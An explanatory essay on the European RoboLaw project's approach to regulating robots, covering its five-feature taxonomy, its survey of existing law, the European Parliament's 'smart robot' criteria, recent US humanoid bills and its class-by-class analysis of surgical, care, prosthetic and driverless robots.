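# RoboLaw's method for regulating robots: a five-feature taxonomy and case-by-case analysis

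## What RoboLaw was asked to find out

RoboLaw, in full "Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe: Robotics facing Law and Ethics", was a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2014. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers from five universities worked on it. Their main product was a set of recommendations for the European Commission, "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" (the Guidelines), dated 22 September 2014. According to *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), an article by six members of the team, RoboLaw was the first project wholly about law and robots to be funded by the Commission's research programmes. Mady Delvaux, who later drafted the European Parliament's report on robot law, told the robotics news site Robohub that RoboLaw had laid the cornerstone for later work.

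### The project and its partners

RoboLaw grew out of work on a rubbish-collecting robot. In 2009 engineers and lawyers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, began working together on DustBot, a European project to build robots that would move through town streets on their own and help collect sorted waste door to door. One of them, DustCart, spent two months on trial in the Tuscan town of Peccioli. The work left the lawyers with practical questions about how the highway code classified DustCart, whether it needed insurance and type approval, and who would pay if it injured somebody. The press release for RoboLaw's launch, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Arriva il “libro bianco” sul “diritto robotico”*, promised that the new project would answer them.

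The project cost €1,908,342, of which the EU contributed €1,497,966, according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the Commission's project record. An Economist article excerpted in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014) understated the EU's share as €1.4 million. The project ran from 1 March 2012 to 31 May 2014, three months longer than the planned 24 months given in LMU Munich's *Project Description*.

Sant'Anna coordinated the work and received the largest share of the EU money, about €659,000. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law there, led the project, and the school's BioRobotics Institute supplied engineers. In the Netherlands, Tilburg University's institute for law, technology and society took charge of mapping the law that already applied to robots. The University of Reading's engineers had experimented with implants in the human body. According to LMU Munich's *Other members of consortium*,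 their main task was to study human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities above the norm.

The German side changed during the project. The launch press release names four partners, including Humboldt University in Berlin but not LMU Munich. Humboldt's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe* records that the philosopher Volker Gerhardt led the university's part. Humboldt completed a report on human enhancement and in March 2013 began a journal issue on the same subject, then handed the issue to LMU, which finished it. LMU also coordinated the project's work on ethics. Later accounts often list LMU and omit Humboldt.

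The project's task also changed. The original objective, recorded in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research, was to study how robotics bears on "hard versus soft law", with a special focus on human enhancement. The *Final Report Summary*, also in CORDIS, gives two broader and less academic research questions: whether existing legal frameworks are adequate and workable now that robots are spreading, and how robotics affects the norms, values and social processes that people hold dear. The finished work treats enhancement mainly as a question about prostheses.

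Soft law consists of codes, standards and guidelines that, unlike hard law, are not binding. Experts can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute, and firms in several countries can follow the same code. Palmerini described the drawbacks of soft law in a paper for the European Parliament, published in Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*. Compliance is voluntary, so nobody can rely on it, and technical standards deal mainly with safety, not with how robots affect people's rights. She therefore thought binding EU rules were more suitable for matters such as liability and privacy.

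### The time machine

The launch press release referred to filling a *vuoto normativo*, a void in the law. Two and a half years later, Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar at Sant'Anna who worked on the project, argued in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that no such void existed. He wrote that existing law regulates a robot as soon as the robot exists, and that in that sense law is faster than any technology.

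His example is a time machine, invented tomorrow, whose first traveller fails to return. The traveller's spouse can sue the inventors under existing law. A judge will have to decide whether the inventors are liable only for negligence or under a stricter standard, whether they had a valid contract with the traveller, and whether rules on travel through space also apply to travel through time. Some lawyers will think the judgment wrong, but the judge must reach one and give legal reasons for it, because judges may not answer *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear".

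Other inventors will then adjust to the ruling. So even if a parliament passes no law on time machines, inventors still face incentives, which nobody chose with time machines in mind. Bertolini concluded that lawmakers need to ask only how to regulate robots, not whether to. He added that opponents of robots would often do better to keep legislators from acting, because existing liability rules may already discourage firms from making some useful devices, such as robotic prostheses.

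The example shows that a court will always reach an answer, but not that anyone can predict it. The project began because researchers and manufacturers complained that the law was too unpredictable for them to properly assess their risks and duties. The answer also need not be sensible. Bertolini himself observed that driverless vehicles would have no right to use the road until legislators defined them and amended the street codes, so applying existing law to them amounts to a ban.

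*Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2015), an Italian legal review from outside the project, describes the European rules as inadequate and full of gaps because they treat every robot as a machine or a product for sale and ignore what particular robots can do. Bertolini could accept most of that. He claims that rules apply, and he wanted lawmakers to examine whether they apply well. It matters to him that lawmakers find out which rules already cover robots before declaring that the legal system cannot handle them, and Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017) follows the same order. Looking back on the project, Leenes and colleagues thought the complaint that law lags behind technology was often a knee-jerk reaction. They noted that civil liability in particular had coped quite satisfactorily with many earlier inventions, but added that establishing whether the law is adequate in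 a given case is not trivial.

### Five areas of existing law

Tilburg was responsible for finding out which rules applied to robots. Its 259-page survey, *Robolaw D3.1* (Leenes, Olislaegers and colleagues, 2012), defined "robot" broadly to include softbots (software agents with no body) and people with robotic prostheses or implants. The researchers found no legislation specific to robots in the countries they examined, so they arranged the material under five legal themes and then worked through three test cases in Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. The test cases did not cover South Korea, which had passed an act in 2008 to promote intelligent robots.

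The RoboLaw researchers found plenty of EU law on health and safety, most of it written to protect factory workers from heavy machinery. Industrial robots even had their own international standard, ISO 10218. Robots outside the factory posed the difficulty. An industrial robot works in an orderly space among trained people, and its safety depends on whether it functions properly, whereas the safety of a service robot in a home or shop depends on how the robot and untrained people behave towards each other. The researchers expected these new settings to need a new wave of regulation. They also noticed that many regimes apply to one machine over its life, from rules on hazardous substances to rules on waste, with special regimes on top if it is a toy or a car, and they left open whether these conflict. The EU has since adopted a Machinery Regulation, which becomes fully applicable only in 2027.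 *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* treats it as a limited and conservative answer to the Parliament's 2017 call for a law on smart robots.

Liability turned out to be harder. A robot cannot itself be liable for damage, but its manufacturer, owner or user can. Under fault rules, they must pay if they could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. Under strict liability, which may apply if the robot counts as a dangerous object or falls under the rules on defective products, a claimant need not prove negligence. A victim may therefore have several people to sue but lack proof, because an accident can result from a combination of hardware, self-learning software, sensors and an unpredictable environment, which is hard to trace back to a human action. RoboLaw did not consider the remedy obvious. Heavy liability may make robots safer and the public more willing to accept them, but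 light liability may bring useful machines to hospitals and roads sooner.

Intellectual property law raised fewer problems for the robot itself, since patents, trademarks and copyright protect it much as they protect other inventions and products. It is less clear who, if anyone, owns a work that a robot produces. The United Kingdom had legislation on computer-generated works, though lawyers disagreed about how to apply it; other countries had none and seemed to refuse protection. Copyright law requires a work to be its author's "own intellectual creation", and the survey found no clear answer to how a court should apply that criterion to a machine's output.

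Many robots record the people around them, so data protection law applies. The duties fall on the data controller, the person responsible for the processing, who will often be the robot's owner. RoboLaw judged that owners could usually comply without much difficulty, especially if engineers built encryption, access controls and a way of asking for consent into the robot. It was less confident about small, highly autonomous devices scattered through everyday surroundings. It may be unclear on whose behalf such a device collects data, or for what purpose, and a device with no screen has few ways to tell people.

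The last theme was the capacity to perform legal transactions, such as making a contract. A care robot, for example, might well have to buy its owner's food, medicine or bus tickets. Robots did not have legal personality in any of the jurisdictions. The law treated them as "mere tools" and attributed their acts to the human being behind them. Legislators could change this, as they did for corporations, and the survey covered what that would take. A register of robots seemed feasible. Ownership of property was more awkward, and somebody would have to represent the robot in court. Programmers could write definite contract terms into the software, but contract law also expects the parties to act with reasonableness and equity, and according to the survey, such vague standards would probably not translate into code.

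### From the survey to the Guidelines

The survey could not settle whether existing law is adequate. In four of the five areas, all but safety, the problems began where no person directly controlled what the machine did, and robots differ greatly in how much direct control people have over them. According to CORDIS, the project's members concluded that the field was too broad either to leave entirely to existing law or to place under a single *lex robotica*. Some robots might need their own rules, while a clever adaptation of existing law would be enough for others. The team therefore had to consider robots class by class, which required more than a survey of the law.

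The RoboLaw team drew up a taxonomy that describes each robot by five features, to bring out the differences that matter legally. The team also needed to know what was at stake for people. A further report covered the human capabilities that robots might restore, assist or enhance, and the team linked these to rights in EU law and national constitutions. The main EU text is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which covers privacy, health care, the rights of the elderly and the integration of people with disabilities, among other things.

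The team wrote a separate document on its method for the ethics. They proposed to study each technology in its setting rather than begin from one general moral theory, to collect arguments from public debate and academic writing, and to ask which values a robot's design already embodies. They meant the result as material for democratic deliberation. Legislators cannot tell from a survey of arguments which side to take, so the project went back to the Charter for a standard.

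An EU research policy, responsible research and innovation, shaped all of this. Under the policy, new technology should be ethically acceptable and serve society's needs, and researchers should involve the people it will affect. The reasoning is that regulators know too little about a young technology's effects to control it well, but once it is established, control has become expensive or impossible. RoboLaw sent questionnaires to groups ranging from robot makers to trade unions and held three meetings, in Reading on 25 June 2013, in Munich on 29 October 2013 and in Pisa on 15 January 2014. The Munich meeting included insurers, car companies, trade unionists, surgeons who operate with robots and associations of self-described cyborgs. The organisers asked which technologies most needed legal and ethical attention, and drew on the replies for their recommendations.

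On 24 September 2014, the project presented its Guidelines, dated two days earlier, to the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs at an afternoon workshop on five topics, including robotics. In their paper for the workshop, published in the volume by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini and Palmerini based their case on competition as much as on rights. They argued that robots would come to European streets and homes anyway, and that if strict rules kept European firms from building them, the machines would arrive with the standards and values of countries such as China and South Korea. The argument fails if Europe can keep such imports out, which they conceded in the footnotes, though they doubted that a ban would last. They urged the EU to act without delay, and to decide whether a robot needs new rules based more on its effect on society and fundamental rights than on its ability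 to operate autonomously or to learn.

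## Describing a robot by five features instead of defining it

Lawyers usually begin a statute by defining what it covers. RoboLaw's researchers could not find a definition of "robot" that covered everything people call a robot and nothing else, so they described each robot by five features instead: its task, environment, nature, interaction with people and autonomy.

### Three tests that fail

According to the Guidelines, most people think of a robot as an autonomous machine that can do what humans do. In the passage, as reproduced on the IT Law Wiki, the team identified three attributes in this idea: a physical body, autonomy and likeness to human beings. Leenes and colleagues argued that none of these is necessary or sufficient for something to be a robot.

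Softbots have no body. The da Vinci surgical system has a body but no real autonomy, because a surgeon controls it remotely. Industrial robots look nothing like people. Designers tend to keep robots looking mechanical, because people find a machine unsettling when it looks too human.

Autonomy is also too broad a criterion. In a workshop paper published by the European Parliament, Bertolini and Palmerini considered an Italian definition of a robot as a machine that carries out work autonomously. A cash dispenser meets this definition because it operates unattended and deals with people, but hardly anybody would call it a robot.

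All these counterexamples depend on an existing idea of which things are robots. Someone who thinks a robot must have a body can reply that a softbot is only a program, and no fact about softbots will prove them wrong. Bertolini and Palmerini did not think there was a fact about which things are robots. They thought the word was useful only as shorthand for a large and varied set of objects. "Robot" is not a technical term in engineering or law. It comes from a science-fiction play by Karel Čapek, who took it from the Czech word for forced labour.

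Specialists have precise definitions, but each suits its own field. The IT Law Wiki quotes several, including one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that requires a mechanism to be programmable in two or more axes and to move within its environment. Another, from the US export regulations, requires, among other things, at least three servo-devices, the motors and controls that position a moving part. Neither definition covers softbots, and the number of servo-devices would be irrelevant to a lawyer concerned with privacy in the home.

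### The five features

Pericle Salvini, of Sant'Anna's BioRobotics Institute, wrote the project's report on the taxonomy in 2013. The team chose the features that appeared most often in existing definitions. In the IT Law Wiki's copy, the passage from the Guidelines mentions "six categories or classes" but lists five. Bertolini and Palmerini's paper and the team's 2017 article also list five, so "six" is probably a mistake.

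The first feature in the Guidelines is task, the purpose for which engineers designed the robot. The team followed convention in dividing tasks into industrial and service applications, but noted that a robot could do any job anyone can think of.

The environment is the space in which the robot acts. It may be physical (outer space, air, land, water or the human body) or non-physical (cyberspace). The team counted the body as an environment, so they could describe a surgical robot and an underwater robot under the same heading.

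Nature is the way a robot exists. Embodied robots may be machines, biological robots or hybrids that combine biological and mechanical parts. The Guidelines give a prosthetic limb as an example of a hybrid. Disembodied robots are software. The team created this category to avoid excluding anything because of its material.

Human-robot interaction covers the mode of interaction, the interface, the roles of the human and the robot, and how close they are to each other. The Guidelines call it a varied category. It is the only one of the five features that lists things to examine without giving a set of values to choose from.

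Finally, autonomy is the robot's independence from a human supervisor while it carries out a task outside the laboratory. A robot may be fully autonomous, partially autonomous, or teleoperated, which means a person controls it from a distance. The laboratory condition is sensible because a vehicle that drives itself on a test track may still need help in traffic.

The 2017 article keeps the five features but puts nature and autonomy first and shortens the descriptions. It describes autonomy as independence from external human control and doesn't mention the laboratory. It describes nature as the material in which the robot manifests itself, which is an odd wording given the reason for the original category. Neither version sets a threshold for partial autonomy.

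Bertolini and Palmerini also described robots in general as machines, with or without a body, that may act alone or under human control or supervision. These machines perform tasks of varying complexity, sometimes changing their surroundings and interacting with people. Nearly every part of the description allows alternatives, so it excludes very little. They accepted this because they meant only to describe robots, not to decide what qualifies as one.

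### Five devices in the taxonomy

The table below applies the features to the four devices that RoboLaw studied in depth and to a softbot. An asterisk marks an entry based on RoboLaw's own description of the device. The other entries are inferred from the definitions above. The word "service" is also inferred, except for the care robot.

| Device | Task | Environment | Nature | Human-robot interaction | Autonomy |
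|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci system | Service: surgery* | Physical: the patient's body* | Embodied: machine | Surgeon directs it from a distance; patient is in contact with it but gives no commands | Teleoperated* |
| Driverless car | Service: transport* | Physical: public roads* | Embodied: machine | Passengers inside and other road users nearby, none of them driving it | Full* |
| Prosthetic hand | Service: restoring a lost function* | Physical: the wearer's body and the objects it grasps | Embodied: hybrid* | Constant contact, through an interface with the nervous system* | Partial |
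| Care robot | Service: assisting elderly and disabled people* | Physical: a home or care institution | Embodied: machine | Close contact with a vulnerable person* | At least partial* |
| Softbot | Service: for example, buying goods | Non-physical: cyberspace* | Disembodied: software* | Through a screen, or with no direct contact | Partial or full* |

The first column is nearly useless for classifying the five devices, because all of them are service robots. The division between industry and services only separates factory arms from everything else. The particular task written after the colon is helpful, but the taxonomy provides no list of tasks.

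The entry for the prosthetic hand depends on whether the robot includes the wearer. The hand alone is a machine, and it becomes a hybrid only together with its wearer. The project's 2012 survey counted the person equipped with the technology as the hybrid system. A lawyer would want to know which is meant, since the manufacturer sells only the hand.

"Care robot" is also too broad for a single row. Palmerini used the term for telepresence machines, which let someone elsewhere see and talk to an elderly person, and for machines that fetch objects or correct the user's movements. A telepresence robot may be entirely teleoperated. The da Vinci system raises a different problem, because one cell has to cover both the surgeon who controls the robot and the patient it may injure.

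A robot's autonomy can also change after the sale. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), treats autonomy as a property of the control software, because the same body can be more or less autonomous depending on the program it runs. It also supplies the thresholds that RoboLaw left out. In a non-autonomous system, a human decides both which actions the robot performs and which movements make up each action. A low-autonomy system works out the movements itself, as a warehouse robot does when it steers round an obstacle. A high-autonomy system also chooses the actions, so a person can tell it to load the dishwasher without specifying the steps. An analyst could add these levels to RoboLaw's last column without changing the other four.

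### Programmability and the traffic light

The table describes five things already classed as robots. Leenes and colleagues conceded that the features do not themselves mark the limits of the term, and tentatively proposed programmability as what distinguishes a robot from other objects. On this view, a robot is an object that can execute a program to carry out specific tasks. Someone must be able to program behaviour into it, and it must be able to carry that behaviour out.

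The criterion of programmability avoids all three of the earlier difficulties, because it does not depend on what the robot is made of, whether it resembles a person, or whether it is autonomous. The da Vinci system needs a program to reproduce the surgeon's movements faithfully, while a surgeon's knife does not need one.

It also makes a traffic light a robot. Leenes and colleagues accepted this, noting that South Africans do call a traffic light a "robot". They held that a traffic light and a driverless car differ in complexity, not in type, since both follow a computer's instructions. The car is more complex because it perceives its surroundings, processes data, makes decisions and moves.

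In 2014 Bertolini and Palmerini rejected autonomy as a criterion, partly because it did not distinguish robots from cash dispensers. In the article they co-wrote three years later, they endorsed programmability, a criterion that cash dispensers and washing machines also meet. Programmability may fairly describe what robots have in common, but it would be a poor way to limit a statute's scope. The article's introduction gives a different reason for regulators to take an interest in robotics, which is that the products display some level of autonomy.

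Leenes and colleagues compared their criterion with a stricter one by the American scholars Neil Richards and William Smart, who define a robot as something built by people that is not biologically alive and shows "both physical and mental agency". The agency need only be apparent, so it is enough that an onlooker would think the machine makes decisions, however it works inside. This definition probably excludes the traffic light, and it excludes the softbot, which has no physical agency. It also makes it doubtful whether the da Vinci system is a robot, because an onlooker who can see the surgeon at work will think the surgeon is making the decisions.

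RoboLaw had already found this wording too narrow. Its 2012 survey used the same wording for what it called traditional robots, including surgical robots, and had to add softbots and hybrid systems separately.

### The Parliament's "smart robot"

Members of the European Parliament still wanted a definition. Mady Delvaux, who drafted the Parliament's report, learned of RoboLaw at a workshop in autumn 2014 and credited it with laying the groundwork for the report. She told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that the project's results were "very inspiring". But Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, described a common definition of smart autonomous robots as "fundamental".

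The Parliament adopted the final text on 16 February 2017. In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members asked the Commission to propose common definitions, taking five characteristics of a smart robot into account:

- It acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses the data.
- It learns from experience and interaction, though this is optional.
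- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

An annex to the same resolution lists only four conditions. It omits the last one, no longer marks learning as optional, and changes the third to "the form of the robot's physical support", which reads more like one of RoboLaw's descriptive features than a condition.

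The texts do not show that the Parliament derived its criteria for smart robots from RoboLaw's five features, although its main list also has five entries and Delvaux praised RoboLaw warmly. Delvaux's draft of May 2016 had only four criteria, and the fifth, the absence of life, appeared later. The Parliament's list omits task and does not treat interaction with people as a separate criterion. The lists also use autonomy differently. In RoboLaw's sense, every robot has some level of autonomy, even if that level is nil, whereas under the Parliament's criteria a machine without autonomy is not a smart robot.

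*European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study for the Parliament, quotes two closer matches. A 2012 ISO standard defines a smart robot by its capacity to sense its environment or interact with external sources and to adapt its behaviour. Under a South Korean act, an intelligent robot perceives its environment, discerns circumstances and moves by itself. Neither resemblance proves borrowing. The criterion that a robot lacks biological life resembles Richards and Smart, or RoboLaw's own 2012 survey, but not the taxonomy.

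RoboLaw's influence on Delvaux's draft is much clearer in the passages on liability. These repeat the project's findings on who can be liable for damage a robot causes, in the same order and nearly the same words as the final report in CORDIS.

The Parliament's definition would leave out much of what RoboLaw studied. A driverless car and many care robots would probably qualify, but a softbot would not, because it has no physical support. Nevejans pointed out that the da Vinci system and most drones also fail the definition, because a person remains part of the decision and they are therefore not autonomous. The prosthetic hand could be argued either way. Delvaux's draft nevertheless asked for minimum qualifications for surgeons who use robots and for a European framework on drones, so it covered devices that its own definition excluded. Nevejans thought a common definition was essential but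 wanted the criteria clarified. She would also have dropped the word "smart", because it might frighten the public or disappoint buyers who expected human-like intelligence.

EU legislators have since addressed some of these characteristics in the Machinery Regulation. It covers autonomy, self-evolving behaviour and human-robot interaction, according to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*.

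### Humanoids in American bills

Recent US bills define robots by their shape. FAI's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) quotes two. Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act in November 2025 to reduce the national-security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. It defines a humanoid as having a body that simulates the human form, with head, torso, arms and legs, or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". The GUARD Act of 2026 would have the intelligence agencies assess whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots belong on the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List. The bill identifies them as robots that use "2 or 4 articulated limbs" to move on the ground.

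FAI tested both bills on a robot with two arms and a wheeled base, a design that has become popular in the past year. The industry sometimes calls these robots "mermaids". The first bill leaves the courts to decide whether a mermaid resembles a human silhouette. The second excludes mermaids outright, along with any robot on six legs. But a mermaid can send data abroad or accept remote commands just as easily as a robot that walks, and those dangers were what worried FAI.

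Human likeness was the weakest of the three tests that RoboLaw rejected. The senators who wrote the bills are concerned about who can reach a robot's data and controls, which has little to do with its shape. But RoboLaw's features would not have given them a clause they could copy into the bills. The taxonomy does not record a robot's shape, and it covers where the robot was made and who can connect to it only if an analyst includes these under interaction.

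Legislators also cannot follow RoboLaw in refusing to define anything, because courts have to know which machines a statute covers. FAI therefore drafted definitions for them to combine, with one or more for the hardware and one or more for the control system. It warned them against using "service robot", which it considered too broad to be useful. It defines a "robot" as a programmable mechanical system that manipulates objects, moves along the ground or does both. This definition excludes anything without a body. It also excludes cars and drones, because FAI expects separate laws for them. It includes most 3D printers, so FAI advises legislators who do not want to regulate those to choose a narrower term, such as "articulated robot".

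## Choosing one class of robot and analysing it in three stages

The taxonomy helps an analyst describe a robot, but not decide whether the robot needs new rules. To decide that, RoboLaw took one class of application at a time, such as surgical robots, and had engineers, ethicists and lawyers examine it in turn.

### The case against a single robot law

In their paper in the volume by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini and Palmerini advised the EU not to write a general code for robots. They argued that robots differ too much to share one set of rules, and that no technical trait by itself justifies special rules.

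Their example is the ability to work unattended, which a robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both have. The vacuum cleaner raises few problems, but the car shares the road with pedestrians and other drivers. The car could also reduce accidents, give children and disabled people more freedom to travel, and change the design of cities. If a statute imposed the same duties on every unattended machine, those duties would be too strict for the vacuum cleaner or too lax for the car. A Vice article that Bertolini was interviewed for makes the same point with a Roomba and a Predator drone.

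A general law can, however, impose stricter duties on more dangerous robots, as the EU later did for artificial intelligence. Someone would still have to work out how dangerous each kind of robot is, and RoboLaw proposed to do that work.

Autonomy can still matter, despite the vacuum cleaner example. For Bertolini and Palmerini, its importance depends on who is exposed to it. They argued that a care robot's partial autonomy makes unforeseen behaviour more likely, and that a frail user may be unable to control it. They therefore wanted stricter standards for healthcare robots than for robots in general use.

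They called this a functional perspective. Under it, lawmakers should judge a rule by its incentives and effects, and a robot by its effect on people and their rights. Its technical traits are only part of the evidence. Lawmakers should also consider whether the market is failing, how a rule would affect competition, how new the technology is, and whether it has military as well as civilian uses.

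Bertolini allowed one exception in Robohub, for robots with "strong autonomy", a term he borrowed from Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed for the ability to decide for oneself and set one's own goals. He thought such a robot might deserve rights and duties because of what it is, regardless of its effects. But he considered these robots science fiction and saw no reason to want them, since people build robots to do as they are told. He treated every other robot, even one that learns, as a product.

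RoboLaw's middle position, with new rules for some robots and adapted law for others, did not require a separate statute for each device. Bertolini and Palmerini envisaged general principles for all robots, supplemented by rules for a single application or for a theme that several applications share, such as liability. For some purposes, they also grouped surgical robots, prostheses and care robots, which have little in common technically but all serve health and the inclusion of vulnerable people.

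### Which four, and why

The team chose driverless vehicles, surgical robots, robotic prostheses (with exoskeletons) and care robots. Bertolini writes in Robohub that they considered each application's novelty, relevance and possible impact on society. Healthcare robots seemed especially likely to improve many people's lives, and driverless vehicles might prevent fatal accidents. Healthcare also suited a project advising the Commission because, as CORDIS notes, public health falls within the EU's powers.

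The engineers' expertise also limited the choice of robots. The team left out military robots, which raise complex political questions, and drones, although Bertolini was certain they would change many aspects of life. He maintained that the method would work for any robot and hoped to study others if the project received more money.

This omission matters more than he suggested. The team regarded all four applications as largely desirable and spent much of its effort on ways to encourage them. Yet the method is also meant to identify robots that lawmakers should discourage. Bertolini and Palmerini accepted that a ban or moratorium might be right if careful design could not prevent a robot from harming people's dignity, health or privacy. An armed robot or a police drone would have been a much harder test of that part of the method than a prosthetic hand. In 2017 Leenes and colleagues looked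 briefly at surveillance drones. They pointed out that the operator cannot rely on the consent of the people filmed, and that some built-in safeguards, such as automatic blurring of faces, would often be too rigid.

### From engineering to ethics to law

Each chapter of the Guidelines on a class of robot begins with the engineers explaining how the device works and which technical problems remain. For surgery, they concentrated on the da Vinci system. Leenes and colleagues describe a console for the surgeon and a unit beside the patient with four arms, three for instruments and one for a camera. A computer between the console and the arms filters out the surgeon's hand tremor and scales the movements to make them more accurate. The system does not give the surgeon a proper sense of touch, which makes it difficult to distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue, or to stitch and tie knots inside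 the body. Wires sometimes break and instruments sometimes lock, though critical failures appear to be rare.

The engineers' description suggests that much of the danger depends on how well the surgeon has learned to work with the robot. A lawyer who read only the sales brochure might miss this and look for the danger in the robot itself.

The ethicists then study the device in its setting. Tilburg's study of driverless cars, summarised in CORDIS, concluded that safety was important but not always the most important value. A society may sometimes put comfort, privacy, freedom, equality or the pleasure of driving first. Leenes and colleagues added that the same value can count both for and against driverless cars. Someone who loves driving loses autonomy by becoming a passenger in their own car, while a blind person gains it.

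Ethicists also examine the values that engineers have built into a design. Leenes and colleagues give the example of a smart home for a man with dementia. The cooker and taps turned themselves off if he left them on for too long, but he could override them. This made him safer without taking control away from him. If the designers had left out the override, they would have made a moral choice to put his safety ahead of his control.

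It is unclear how much ethical theory this stage involves. Bertolini wrote in Robohub that the team applied existing ethical theories, but in its own document on ethics the team had declined to start from a general theory. Both accounts can be true if the ethicists drew arguments from existing theories without committing to any one of them.

The lawyers finish the analysis by identifying the rules that already apply and working out what incentives those rules give manufacturers and users. They then decide whether the incentives are desirable and propose alternatives if they are not. The chapter ends with recommendations that a legislator could use.

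### A certificate for surgeons

For surgical robots, the lawyers began with Directive 93/42/EEC on medical devices. The da Vinci system was a Class IIb device under the directive, one of the higher-risk classes, and its manufacturer had to pass a conformity procedure before selling it in the EU. The directive covered the machine's function, design and construction. According to Leenes and colleagues, it did not cover risks from the interaction between the robot and the surgeon.

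Bertolini and Palmerini reported that any doctor could operate with a robot if the hospital had one, without needing a special qualification or previous experience. RoboLaw's researchers learned of this problem by interviewing surgeons and others who worked with the machines.

The project proposed a European certificate for surgeons. Medical faculties or university hospitals would run courses that combined lectures, simulator practice and participation in real operations, and ended with an examination. Surgeons would have to take further courses to keep the certificate valid and update it for newer machines. A common certificate would also make it easier for them to work in other member states.

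The threat of a malpractice suit already gives hospitals a reason to train their staff. Leenes and colleagues thought this might not be enough, because a suit comes after the operation, when the patient may already be dead. That argument is persuasive, but the American litigation is weaker evidence. Many plaintiffs accused Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer of the da Vinci system, of failing to train surgeons properly, but in 2013 a jury in Washington State cleared the company of failing to prepare a surgeon whose patient died. Leenes and colleagues also admitted that they could not tell whether litigation over surgical robots was unusual in a country with so many medical lawsuits.

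It is also uncertain whether the problem is specific to robots. Bertolini and Palmerini mentioned that since 2009 the United States had required trainees specialising in laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery, to obtain a recognised qualification, and surgeons can perform laparoscopy without a robot. Perhaps any sufficiently difficult technique needs a certificate. Either way, the proposal illustrates the functional perspective, because RoboLaw wanted a new rule for a robot that has no real autonomy.

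### Voluntary codes and binding rules

A recommendation also has to specify the kind of rule. Bertolini and Palmerini suggested a voluntary code of conduct for robotics, modelled on the one the Commission recommended for nanotechnology research in 2008. Products that complied with the code would count as safe and ethically acceptable, which would give firms a commercial reason to follow it. A hospital short of trained staff could ignore a voluntary scheme, and Bertolini and Palmerini included staff qualifications, such as the surgeon's certificate, among the matters that might need binding EU rules.

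For product safety, they combined the two. A binding act would oblige manufacturers to meet technical standards, and independent experts would write a standard for each class of robot and update it often. Existing legislation was too general. The medical devices directive covered both surgical gloves and exoskeletons, and the 2006 machinery directive covered almost any assembly with a moving part. Fosch Villaronga and Golia compared public rules with private standards for robots and likewise found that public rules protect a broad range of interests but are often too abstract to understand or apply.

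Private standards have a different weakness. Leenes and colleagues warned that the bodies that write them may favour industry over less powerful groups, including the people who use the robots, and that democratic control over these bodies is poor. RoboLaw's answer was to let experts decide questions of safety and the legislature decide questions of rights. That division is hard to maintain because some questions involve both. Whether a man with dementia may override his cooker affects his safety and his freedom, and a committee on household appliances could easily treat it as a question of safety alone.

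### Lasting rules and predictable rules

The strongest theoretical objection to regulating robots class by class is that law should be technology-neutral, meaning that legislators should regulate a technology's harmful effects and not the technology itself. A rule that requires drivers to take reasonable care can remain useful through many generations of cars, while a rule about a particular sensor may be out of date within a few years. But "reasonable care" gives the manufacturer of a driverless car little idea of what to build. Leenes and colleagues treated this conflict between technology neutrality and legal certainty as a dilemma that regulators must manage because they cannot eliminate it.

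RoboLaw's tailored rules favour certainty, so they are likely to age quickly. As Vice noted, studying each application separately also takes time, during which the technology continues to change.

In response, the project proposed putting the parts of the rules that go out of date fastest into standards, which experts can revise without a new statute. Leenes and colleagues also recommended periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless legislators renew it. They cited the EU's revision of its medical device rules, which began in 2008 and was still waiting for final adoption in early 2017. They argued that even then the new text didn't adequately address cyberattacks on implants. But if manufacturers expect the rules to change every two years, they lose some of the certainty that tailored rules were supposed to provide.

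More abstract wording would not solve every problem either. Courts distinguish between a person's body and belongings, for instance when they limit searches. Leenes and colleagues doubted that this distinction would work for a prosthesis wired permanently into the nervous system. A broader definition of "device" would not help, because legislators first need to decide what they want to protect by protecting the body. Studying prostheses might lead them to that question, but the answer would affect much more than prosthetics law.

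### Robots with more than one job

Separate rules also cost money. Manufacturers have to find out which rules cover their product, authorities need expertise in each set, and disputes arise at the boundaries. Leenes and colleagues asked at what level regulators should draw those boundaries, but did not answer. Regulators could write rules for service robots in general, for personal care robots, or for a category as narrow as "non-social personal assistant robots". They could also treat a care robot for the elderly like a medical robot, or group it with companion robots and robotic toys.

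One possible reply is that RoboLaw calls for separate analysis of each class, not necessarily separate legislation. If two analyses lead to the same rule, one statute can contain it. This answers much of the objection about cost, but it assumes that each robot belongs to a single class.

Care robots, one of the method's four classes, were already difficult to analyse in 2014. Bertolini and Palmerini described Robot-ERA, an EU project that developed three cooperating robots for elderly people. One helped in the home, another carried goods around the apartment building, and the third went out to the shops. They concluded that care robots had so many possible functions that nobody could yet analyse their risks in detail or say which liability scheme would suit them best.

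Splitting the class would help with Robot-ERA, whose street robot could follow traffic rules while the domestic robot followed rules for the home. But if a single machine did all three jobs, splitting the class would not help, and RoboLaw would have to attach its rules to each use. The robot would need to meet a care standard before anyone used it to lift a patient, and a traffic standard before it crossed a road. The proposed surgeon's certificate already works somewhat like this, since it governs what a doctor may do with the robot.

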